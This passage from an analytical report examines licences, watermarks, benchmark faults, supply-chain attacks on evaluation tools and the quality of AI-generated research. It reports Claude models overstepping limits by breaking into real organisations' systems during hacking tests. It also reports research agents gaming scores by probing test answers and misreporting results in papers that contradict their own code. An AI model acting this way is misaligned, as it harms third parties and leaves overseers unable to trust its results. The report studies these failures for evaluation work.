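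Journals are closer to their authors than Sakana is to its users, and even they get poor compliance. A study by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University, reported in The Scientist, compared articles from journals with and without AI policies. Most articles that showed signs of AI use did not disclose it, whatever the journal's policy. Some of those authors may only have polished their English, which is a much smaller omission than the student's. Still, a software licence is unlikely to succeed where journals' rules mostly fail. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) calls for new ways to track whether users comply with such licence terms.

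The duty also doesn't clearly extend to the text itself. The GPL has an explicit rule on this, and covers a program's output only if the output is itself a work based on the program. The student's paper consists of a language model's words, perhaps with some formatting from Sakana's template, and contains none of the code that ran the experiments, so Sakana's copyright in the code gives it little or no hold over the paper. The duty falls on the student, who accepted the licence, and doesn't pass to anyone who later acquires the paper. If the student sold the paper to somebody else who then submitted it, the buyer would not have agreed to the licence.

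### Watermarks

Software can also add the label automatically. *TinyScientist* (Yu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that, like The AI Scientist, turns a short statement of a topic into a complete paper. The program watermarks every paper, and its developers do not intend the papers for publication until a person has verified them. Users must act to comply with Sakana's licence, whereas TinyScientist marks papers even if users never read the terms.

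TinyScientist's mark doesn't work on people who want to remove it. The code is public, so anyone who can program can delete the step that adds the mark. A mark printed on a page is also lost when somebody copies the text into a new document, and TinyScientist can produce plain text as well as PDFs.

A statistical watermark is harder to remove because it lies in the choice of words. Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the last few words to sort the vocabulary into groups, such as a favoured half and an unfavoured half, and makes the favoured words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can repeat the sorting and count the favoured words. In 1,000 words of ordinary text, about 500 will be favoured, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 600 is more than six standard deviations above that, which almost never happens by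 chance.

Rewording the text is the obvious attack, since new words in a new order no longer match the sorting. *AutoMark* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents invent and test one watermark of this kind after another. The researchers gave the agents access to outside AI models mainly to let them try paraphrasing attacks.

Watermarking text from research-generation software faces a more basic obstacle. A statistical watermark works by adjusting a language model's word choices, which only whoever runs the model can do. The AI Scientist usually gets its text from models run by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Its developers could add a watermark only when a user runs an open-weight model, and that user could switch it off.

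### The argument over use restrictions

Supporters of these licences accept that some violators will go uncaught. Slides from AI-MAT-RG argue that large organisations with good lawyers will comply to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, and that the licences encourage a culture of responsible sharing even where nobody sues. This is plausible for companies and universities, where a research office that reads v2's licence will probably tell its staff to disclose. A criminal who downloads a red-teaming tool to attack a real chatbot is much less likely to comply.

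The FSF rejects licences that require responsible use. In a letter that wxie (2026) republished in *RAIL*, it calls any licence that denies users their freedom "by definition nonfree and unethical", and argues that people who want less social injustice should oppose limits on how software can be used. The definition alone won't persuade someone who would give up a little freedom to reduce surveillance slightly.

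A stronger objection, at least for safety tools, is that the bans can restrict the people doing the testing. The standard RAIL source code licence, reproduced in the ScanCode LicenseDB collection, forbids using the software to infer a person's race, religion, location or state of health. To find out whether a chatbot can work out where people live from their posts, a researcher has to make it try. The researcher could argue that a test on invented people isn't surveillance, but many would rather pick a tool with an MIT licence than ask a lawyer.

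Disclosure is a milder demand, because it leaves people free to use the software for anything. In March 2025 the Open Source Initiative's review list discussed whether an open-source licence can require it, but did not settle the question. The list was considering ModelGo, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a model's output to say that it may contain AI-generated content. Josh Berkus saw "no parallel in accepted non-AI licenses" and compared the rule to a requirement to advertise. The licence's author answered that it restricted no use and only made people label what they shared. Riehle (2025), in *Notice requirement for model output*, added that researchers already have to declare AI use when they submit articles.

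Sakana's disclosure rule seems worth having even if Sakana never sues anyone. An honest user can comply by writing one sentence, and people who hadn't thought about disclosure learn from the rule that it is expected. The longer lists of banned uses don't suit evaluation tools well, because people using those tools often need to produce the banned behaviour.

### Code that an AI wrote

All these licences assume that somebody owns the code. In the United States, a work with no human author has no copyright. An appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), but it didn't have to decide how much human work would be enough, because Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that prompts alone generally don't make the user an author. People own the parts they write themselves, and they can own a creative selection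 or arrangement of what the AI produced. Under British law, which matters for Inspect, the copyright in a computer-generated work has since 1988 belonged to the person who made the arrangements for creating it, but the government has consulted on abolishing that rule.

An American developer who describes an evaluation to a coding agent and accepts the result may therefore hold copyright in little of it. Without copyright, an MIT licence loses only its requirement to give credit. The GPL loses much more, because a company can distribute a closed-source version without infringing anyone's copyright. A use-restricted licence would have to rely on contract alone. In practice, most projects mix human and AI-written code without recording which is which, so a cautious company would still treat all of it as protected by copyright.

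Another difficulty with copyleft is that, as Hatta observes, the rules of free software presuppose a well-defined source from which the running program is built. If a developer changes a program by editing a prompt and having an agent rewrite the code, other people may need the prompt as much as the code, but the GPL was not written with prompts in mind.

AI-written code may also be under someone else's copyright. pyOpenSci, which organises reviews of scientific Python packages, warns that language models sometimes produce near-exact copies of code from their training data without the copyright notice. Omitting the notice breaks even a permissive licence. pyOpenSci holds the person who submits a package responsible for where all of its code came from, and the Software Sustainability Institute also holds authors responsible for what their AI tools produce.

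Contributors often have to promise that they have the right to license their code. CAIS's *License and Usage Terms*, for an MIT-licensed program that uses language models for research, requires them to agree that their code is their "original work or properly licensed" and that they have the right to license it. Someone who has only prompted an agent can't easily know whether either is true. Software Freedom Conservancy's *LLM-Backed Generative AI Recommendations Published By SFC*, which gives advice on AI-assisted contributions, concedes that no single statement can deal with the problem.

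The AI Scientist and TinyScientist write the code for their experiments as well as the paper. A user who publishes that code under an MIT licence may be licensing some lines that nobody owns and others whose owner was never asked for permission.

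## How do errors and tampering in testing tools affect safety claims?

Under the licences, users must find a test's faults themselves, and a fault can damage a safety claim whether it raises or lowers the score. Suppose a company adds extra safeguards to any model that solves half the tasks in a hacking test. If a model capable of solving 55% scores only 45% because some tasks have missing files, the company will release it without the safeguards. In a test of how often a model refuses dangerous requests, a score that is too high is the harmful error. Errors that make a model look more dangerous than it is do less damage, though they can delay a useful model or make a competitor's model look reckless.

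### Kinds of fault

The simplest fault is a wrong answer key, which penalises correct answers and rewards models that make the same mistake as the question writer. A task can also be broken even when its key is right, for example because the instructions leave out something the model needs to know.

Scorers can reject correct answers even to easy questions. In a benchmark described in Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), the correct answer was "$5", but the scorer rejected "$5.00" and "5 dollars". Scorers can also be too generous. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Yuxuan Zhu et al., 2025) found that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted trivial results, including empty replies, as successes, which overstated performance by 38%.

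An AI model used as a scorer may apply different standards from a human expert. Error bars don't reveal this, because they measure only random variation. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends collecting 50 to 100 human ratings and using them to correct the AI judge's scores.

Badly configured tools usually lower a model's score. An agent in a hacking test might have two minutes for a command that takes three, or run out of turns. Some models need more turns because they state a plan in one turn and carry it out in the next, so a tight limit can penalise them for something that has little to do with ability. Inspect Evals advises test writers to let a capable model try the task first and see how much time and how many turns it uses.

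Changes to other people's software or websites can also lower scores. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer. Zhu and colleagues found that it underestimated performance on its Chrome tasks by 28% because the websites had changed since its developers wrote the scorer.

Any of these faults does more harm when it is silent. If a test crashes, the user knows something is wrong. But a scorer might record a lost connection to the judge model as a wrong answer, and the run would then finish normally with a low score. In 2025, users complained to Arcadia Impact about poorly configured tools and undetected reward hacking, in which a model gets the mark without doing the task. Inspect Evals now tells contributors to let broken code crash unless they have a clear reason not to. It also warns that a custom statistic that reads marks from the wrong field gives the right figure when each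 question runs once but can give a wrong one when the user repeats the questions.

### How often tests are wrong

The best recent figures come from SWE-bench Pro, a programming test with 731 public tasks taken from the history of real software projects. The model reads a description of a change and writes the code, and hidden tests check whether the code works. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro after finding serious faults in its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified, and in 2026 it audited SWE-bench Pro too.

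OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the hidden tests, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true rate could be higher, because the reviewers did not examine the 445 unflagged tasks.

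Most of the faults made tasks harder than they should have been. Some hidden tests required details missing from the description, and some descriptions suggested the wrong behaviour. But other hidden tests checked too little, so an incomplete change could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%.

The scores are further evidence that the faults could raise results as well as lower them. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70%. The best models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks, either because the checks were weak or because they guessed what the checks wanted. They may also have seen some of the original code in training. OpenAI sells some of the models that the benchmark ranks, so it has an interest in how people read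 the results, but its audit casts doubt on its own progress as much as anyone's.

Humanity's Last Exam had errors in its answer key. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the test from about 2,500 very hard questions submitted by experts. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, checked the chemistry and biology questions that had no images. Its agent searched the literature, and human experts then checked a sample. FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers to these questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, and it probably isn't a gas.

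Scale AI then ran its own check and put the rate at 18%. The two teams probably used different standards for what counted as an error, because experts often disagree about questions at the edge of a field. Either rate is high for an exam, possibly because the organisers did not require reviewers to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes.

Checking every question by hand is expensive, so *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics to pick out suspicious ones. The method assumes that a benchmark measures a single ability, as people implicitly do when they report only an average score. If so, strong models should do better than weak ones on nearly every question, and the statistics for each question should fall within a predictable range. A question that the best models miss and weaker models get right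 falls outside it. A language model reviews the flagged questions, and experts then decide which are faulty. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty, but this figure doesn't show how many faulty questions the method missed.

According to Stanford HAI, as many as one question in twenty was invalid. That is far below the rate for SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and have more parts that can break. Even so, correcting the errors moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place in a ranking.

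CAISI's chart of hacking ability depends on the same assumption, so CAISI could run a similar check on its own data, except on tasks that no model solves.

### Audits of safety tests

All these audits looked mainly at tests of general capability. Safety decisions depend on these, and OpenAI says the test results inform its choices about releasing models. But comparable audits of tests for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour are harder to find.

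Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist for agent tests to CVE-Bench, the hacking test that CAISI used alongside Cybench, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33%. Zhu also led the team that built CVE-Bench. Souly and colleagues studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. They found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that earlier studies had exaggerated how well jailbreaks work, because the studies' scorers gave credit for replies that didn't refuse but were useless to a criminal. Safety tests therefore have the same kinds of fault, but neither study gives a share of broken tasks to compare with OpenAI's 30%.

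OpenAI's figure should not be applied to safety tests. The tasks in SWE-bench Pro came from old pull requests, with tests that programmers had written to check one particular change. Cybench's scorer only compares a short string of text, so the benchmark's faults are more likely to be in its files and set-up. A Petri score is an AI judge's opinion of a conversation, so people would have to agree on the right scores before they could count the errors.

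### Checking a copy against the original

Contributors to Inspect Evals often applied the 5% rule that Abbas and colleagues described to only a small sample of a test's questions, which gives an imprecise score. If the published score is 60% and the contributor runs 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 10 points, either side of the score. Narrowing it to 5 points either side takes 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05², or about 370 questions. If the rule means 5% of the published score, the margin is only 3 points, and the contributor needs more than 1,000 questions.

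If a fault in the new version lowered the model's true score to 52%, a 100-question test would still give a result within 5 points of the published score about 30% of the time, and the contributor would probably accept the faulty version. A perfect copy would fall outside that range about one time in four, and the contributor would look for a fault that didn't exist. With 370 questions, false alarms fall to about 5%, but the faulty version still passes about one time in eight.

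Running the same 100 questions several times averages out the model's own randomness but not the luck of which questions the contributor drew. Abbas and colleagues measure both sources of variance by asking 100 random questions ten times each. They stop adding repeats once the variance from the model's randomness, divided by the number of repeats, is small compared with the variance between questions. If the model's randomness made up a third of the total variance in the example, even endless repeats would narrow the interval only from 9.6 points to 7.8.

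With a small budget, it is better to compare the two versions question by question, as Abbas and colleagues do when they compare two models. Suppose both versions mark the same 100 answers and differ on only eight, which the original marks right and the new version marks wrong. The average difference is 8 points with a standard error of about 2.7, so the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 13 points. The interval excludes zero, so 100 questions are enough to reveal the fault. However, the contributor needs either a working copy of the original scorer or its result for every question, and these results are not always published.

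Percentages are even less useful for long agent tasks. A test may have only a few dozen tasks, and the model may solve none of them. Two versions of the test then both give a score of zero, whether or not either one works. In those cases, contributors had to read the logs to check that the agent wasn't failing because of an easily fixed problem.

A perfect match also shows only that the copy behaves like the original. A volunteer who ported SWE-bench Pro faithfully would port its broken tasks as well. When many organisations use the same copy, its mistakes can affect all their results, a risk that Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. If UK AISI and CAISI both ran the Inspect Evals version of a test and got the same result, the agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked. For new evaluations in the register, the comparison with published results is now mostly up to their authors.

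### Poisoned packages

Someone can tamper with a test by compromising a package that the testing tool depends on, without having to get a bad pull request past the tool's maintainers. Installing a tool such as Inspect also installs its dependencies and their dependencies, which can add up to dozens of packages the user has never heard of. Unless the user has fixed the versions, the installer fetches the newest compatible version of each from PyPI. The packages' code runs with the user's permissions, which for an evaluator often include API keys for AI companies' models. A sandbox doesn't protect against this, because the packages run outside it with the rest of the tester's software.

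In March 2026 attackers used this route against LiteLLM, a package that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in a single format (PyPI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The attack began with Trivy, a scanner that developers use to look for security flaws. Dora and Berenstein (2026) explain in *LiteLLM supply chain compromise* that a group called TeamPCP put malicious code into a release of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system always fetched the latest Trivy and gave it access to all the system's secrets, including the token for publishing on PyPI, which a scanner did not need. On 24 March the attackers used the token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

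Those versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from users' machines and sent them to an internet address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, wrote that someone with control of the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots flooded the discussion.

PyPI blocked the poisoned LiteLLM package after 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the index and published a step-by-step timeline. Users downloaded the poisoned versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. The normal rate was 1,500 to 2,000 a minute, so PyPI concluded that 40 to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. Many of the downloads probably came from automated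 systems that reinstall everything on each run, so there were fewer victims than downloads. In August the security company Hudson Rock linked a stolen 153-gigabyte archive to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

The attack may have reached some users of AI testing tools. Dora and Berenstein of Giskard, which makes software for testing AI applications, warned that anyone who had installed the software's open-source version that day might have received the poisoned LiteLLM as a dependency. Giskard's paying customers were safe because its commercial service had pinned an older version of LiteLLM. LangWatch, which also makes evaluation software, said that pinning had protected its customers too. Depscope's *garak*, an entry in a package index, lists LiteLLM among the 58 dependencies of garak, Nvidia's open-source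 scanner for weaknesses in language models. Some garak users may therefore have been exposed, though a dependency list is not evidence that anyone lost data.

The malware was meant to steal credentials, and none of these accounts mentions Inspect or describes a changed test result. But malicious code that runs alongside a scorer can alter any number in the program's memory, so somebody who wanted a model to look safe could turn a few failures into passes. This may be harder to notice than credential theft, which victims often discover when the thieves use the credentials, because few people would question a slightly better score.

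LiteLLM tightened its release process, but attackers got through again on 21 October. According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), the cause was a master key that the company had accidentally published in May. Staff had removed the file containing it but never revoked the key. The attackers used it to get an access token that controlled all of LiteLLM's repositories. By the company's early account, they then used three engineers' GitHub accounts, one to change the release process, another to approve the release and the third to delete the records.

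Users downloaded the infected version of LiteLLM about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. The malware ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM, so it would have run during any Inspect evaluation on an infected machine. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

After the March attack, LiteLLM adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which replaces a project's permanent upload token with short-lived credentials for its build system. This prevents attackers from stealing a token and uploading packages directly, as they did in March, but it does not protect against someone who controls the build system. LiteLLM (2026) admits that in October its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature would therefore probably have reassured anyone who checked it.

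Users have two simpler defences, lock files and cooldowns. A lock file records each dependency's version and a hash (a fingerprint computed from the file's contents), and the installer refuses any file that doesn't match. Recording only the version gives weaker protection. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen token could add a poisoned file to an old, trusted release. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI post that Willison (2026) quotes. A cooldown makes the installer ignore any package published in, say, the last three days. Either a lock file or a cooldown would have kept out both LiteLLM attacks, since each lasted less than three hours. A cooldown also delays urgent repairs, unless the user makes an exception for them.

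Inspect would be an attractive target for the same kind of attack, because one person's PyPI account can release both it and Inspect Evals. An attacker who took over that account might be able to send malicious code to government testers and AI companies on the same day.

### Hacking tests with a live internet connection

A faulty test environment can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

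Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test. It later found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI for a fictional company to install. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

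Open-source software doesn't seem to have caused any of this. Anthropic does not blame any open-source tool, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the misconfiguration in the third party's environment. PyPI's only role was hosting the package until its security systems removed it. UK AISI reported a separate incident in August, but the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

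The incidents also changed what Anthropic claimed about its models. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had said they believed everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Its testing before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. None of its hacking exercises had mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world while offering no solution within the permitted systems. Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise of that kind to the tests it runs before each release.

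## How does research-generation software work, and how good is its output?

After the hacking incidents, Anthropic's staff interpreted the results and later changed their interpretation. In research-generation software, AI agents both run the tests and interpret the results.

### From a topic to a paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the two versions of Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, which follow much the same steps. The first modifies working code that the user supplies for a simple experiment, while the second writes its own code from scratch.

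The user first gives the program an area of machine learning, and a language model proposes research ideas, each with a title, a reason it would be interesting and an experiment plan. In the first version, the model also rates its ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. Its instructions are to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student who is looking to publish a paper". The program then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and drops any idea that looks too similar to published work.

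The second version then writes code and runs experiments as a branching search. A model writes a short plan and a script, and the program runs the script for up to an hour. If the script crashes, the program records the error and marks the attempt as buggy. If it works, the program draws graphs, and a model that can read images checks them for faults such as missing labels. The program then picks several attempts to develop further, sometimes choosing a buggy one to repair and otherwise choosing the working attempts that another model finds most promising.

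This search runs in four rounds. The first gets a basic version working, the second tunes the settings, and the third runs the main experiments. The fourth removes parts of the method to see which ones matter (an ablation study). After each round, a model chooses the best attempt as the starting point for the next.

In one run, the program looked for a way to stop image classifiers from relying on shortcuts. It made handwritten digits whose colours revealed the answer and tested whether slowing part of the training made a model ignore the colours. Later it added photographs of faces and birds and corrected several of its mistakes, including a badly balanced split of the data. Choosing the best of many attempts favours lucky ones, so Sakana's researchers also prompted the program to repeat the experiments it had selected for a paper.

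The program keeps notes on each result, like a laboratory journal. To write the paper, a model fills in a blank conference template section by section from the notes and graphs. It searches Semantic Scholar again, for up to 20 rounds, and writes a reason for each citation it adds.

Finally, an Automated Reviewer grades the paper. A model writes five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, then acts as the chair and decides whether to accept it. Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on papers whose acceptance decisions they knew. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so guessing scores about 50%. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an experiment where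 two committees judged the same papers.

The Automated Reviewer is about as accurate as people overall but much worse at keeping out weak papers. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, whereas the human committees accepted only 17% of each other's rejections. The committees were much more likely to make the opposite mistake and reject a paper that another committee had accepted. Keeping out weak papers is the main thing a user needs from the Automated Reviewer when nobody else will read the paper first.

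Lu and colleagues also found that the program's papers improve with newer language models and with more experiments per paper. Both findings are based on scores from the Automated Reviewer, so they are evidence that a lenient AI judge rates the papers higher. The papers may well be better too, since newer models write better code.

### How little the user has to do

AutoResearchClaw, an open-source program from a group led by the University of North Carolina, divides the work into 23 stages. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, describe several additions to the basic pipeline. Three agents argue about each set of hypotheses, one proposing bold ideas, another asking what is practical and a third looking for weaknesses. Three more argue about the results. When an experiment fails, the program either repairs it or goes back for a new hypothesis. It also checks every number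 in the main sections of the paper it generates against the recorded experimental results, and looks up every reference in public databases.

The program is designed to let a person intervene at three points: after it has chosen which papers to read, after it has designed the experiments, and before it exports the final paper. In "Full-Auto" mode it doesn't pause at any of them, so the user enters a topic and receives a formatted paper.

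The developers do not recommend running the software without human involvement. The release notes in aiming-lab's *AutoResearchClaw v0.4.0* describe the program as "no longer purely autonomous" and introduce modes in which people take part. Liu and colleagues compared seven modes on ten topics, scoring each paper from 1 to 10 with a pass mark of 5. Full-Auto produced eight valid papers, of which two passed. When a person helped at six selected points, such as choosing hypotheses and designing experiments, seven of eight passed. When a person had to approve every stage, five of ten passed. Ten topics are too few to give precise rates, but the gap between two passes and seven is large. Approving every stage probably helped less because most approvals added no information.

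One topic was a comparison of ways to estimate how well a model will perform on new data. In Full-Auto mode, the program compared eight methods and reported zero bias for all of them. A statistician would have noticed at once that the experiment had gone wrong. The program wrote the paper anyway, and the number check passed it because the zeros were in the records. In the other run, a person told the program to check whether the methods gave different results, and it produced a usable if modest comparison.

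The number check catches invented numbers. When Liu and colleagues switched it off, five of ten papers passed, up from three. They read those five and found that three contained values no experiment had produced.

### Three papers at a workshop

The best-known evidence on the quality of such papers comes from a test Sakana ran in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative results. Its organisers and the conference's leaders agreed to the test in advance, and Sakana agreed to withdraw any paper that was accepted.

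One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The successful paper reported that a new training method had failed to help neural networks combine familiar concepts in new ways. Sakana AI says this paper outscored 55% of the papers by human authors. The organisers told the team that they would very probably have accepted it, but Sakana withdrew it before the final review, when they could still have rejected it.

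Nobody edited the papers, but Lu and colleagues filtered the program's output by hand at each stage, choosing ideas that suited the workshop, code that did what the paper described and correct formatting. They point out that the program would have produced the same papers without the filtering, only among others and at a higher total cost. Even so, the test measured the program together with skilled human selection, so a user who runs it once and submits the result should expect worse.

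The workshop also accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference, so two of three average papers would typically have been accepted. Three papers are too few to settle much, though, since three average ones would do as badly as Sakana's about one time in five. Sakana's own researchers judged one of the three good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference. They also found citation errors, such as crediting a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 author when two others had invented it in 1997.

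### What reviewers miss without the code

ResearchArena gives a broader picture because its developers counted every paper, not just the best. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave short written guidelines to three general-purpose coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each.

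The researchers first used an AI reviewer from Stanford that reads only the manuscript. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 they calculated for a typical human submission to ICLR. But the reviewer is bad at telling good papers from bad. On 200 ICLR papers, it scored the accepted ones only 0.25 points above the rejected ones, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers.

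They then let the three agents review every paper with access to its code and logs. Scores dropped for all three agents' papers, by 0.85 points for Claude Code's. Two of the human researchers also worked together to check each paper's claims against the files.

| Agent | Score from the manuscript alone | Paper contradicts the code or results | Invented or wrong references | Too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
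| Claude Code | 5.45 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Codex reported its work most honestly but did not get the best score. It often presented its papers as small pilot studies, which kept its claims accurate but its evidence thin. Someone who read only the manuscripts would have preferred Claude Code's papers, although nearly a third of them did not match their own files. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

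More computing power did not fix the problem, which lay in how the agents designed and reported experiments. When the experiments were repeated with Codex on much more powerful hardware, its average score in the reviews with code access fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

The figures describe agents from the first half of 2026, and the spread between the three suggests that the rate of invention depends heavily on the model and could fall quickly. The human inspection was not blind either, but checking a paper's numbers against the results file takes little subjective judgement.

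### Agents attempt someone else's question

A reviewer may not be able to tell in a few hours whether a paper makes real progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used graders who had already spent months on the same question. In their method, called shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so that it could not look up the answer. The paper's own authors then graded the agent's attempt as if it were a conference submission.

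They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, partly by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when data in tables has changed so much that a model trained to read such tables is no longer reliable. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI models, additional money for processors, and full internet access.

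The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second, objected that the agent had made "a huge leap" in concluding that no signal could work after a few had failed.

Both agents did all the engineering by themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators before the study. Eleven answered a question about whether the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix, and nine of them expected that to happen. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the human authors' initial ones.

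The agents failed at the next stage. The one working on tables tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within fourteen hours and spent most of the remaining days defending a negative result. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both tested ideas on small sets of examples they had picked or made themselves, and treated failure on those examples as final. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses the human authors later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

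The agents were at least honest. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against those claims, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught every case. This record is much better than the one in ResearchArena, and the checking instructions may explain the improvement as much as the newer model does.

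There are reasons to discount the result. It covers two papers, and the graders knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results. But some of the faults don't depend on opinion. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and the one on personas had no figures in its main text, where the human authors' paper had 15.

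A second run on the tables question, using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, had most of the same problems, except that this agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. The researchers could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They plan further tests on a larger set of papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Opus 5 and, if they can get access, Fable 5.

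### A safety problem with a score

Two Anthropic studies gave agents safety problems in which a computer could mark every attempt, and the agents did far better.

The first concerns how people might supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers study this with a weak AI model in place of the human. The weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers then test whether the stronger model can outperform the weak one.

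In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on the correct answers. If the strong model gets 65% after training on the teacher's faulty labels instead, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points, a score of 0.25. A score of 1 means it did as well as it would have with the correct answers.

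In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best scored 0.23. Then nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days. Each started from a different vague suggestion, ran its own experiments and posted its findings to a shared forum. Their best method scored 0.97. The agents worked for about 800 hours in total and cost around $18,000.

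These figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the final test more like practice material, so the 0.97 is probably a little too high.

Some agents also gamed the score. Agents could see the test questions but not the answers, so some changed one answer at a time and resubmitted. If the score went up, the new answer was right. They did this for the five questions they were least sure of. Others trained the same model many times with different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. On a mathematics task, where the models had to judge whether solutions were correct, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On a programming task,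 they ran the programs to see which worked. Both shortcuts gave good scores without the weak teacher, which defeated the purpose of the experiment.

The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked these, agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

The researchers then tested the ideas in other settings. The best method also worked on the mathematics and programming tasks, but another worked on mathematics and failed on programming. The student in the original experiment was a small model with about four billion weights. When the researchers tried one of the top methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and the company's real training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they set up this test badly, having tried only one way of getting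 the large model's own judgements. But they also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

### Ten alignment failures

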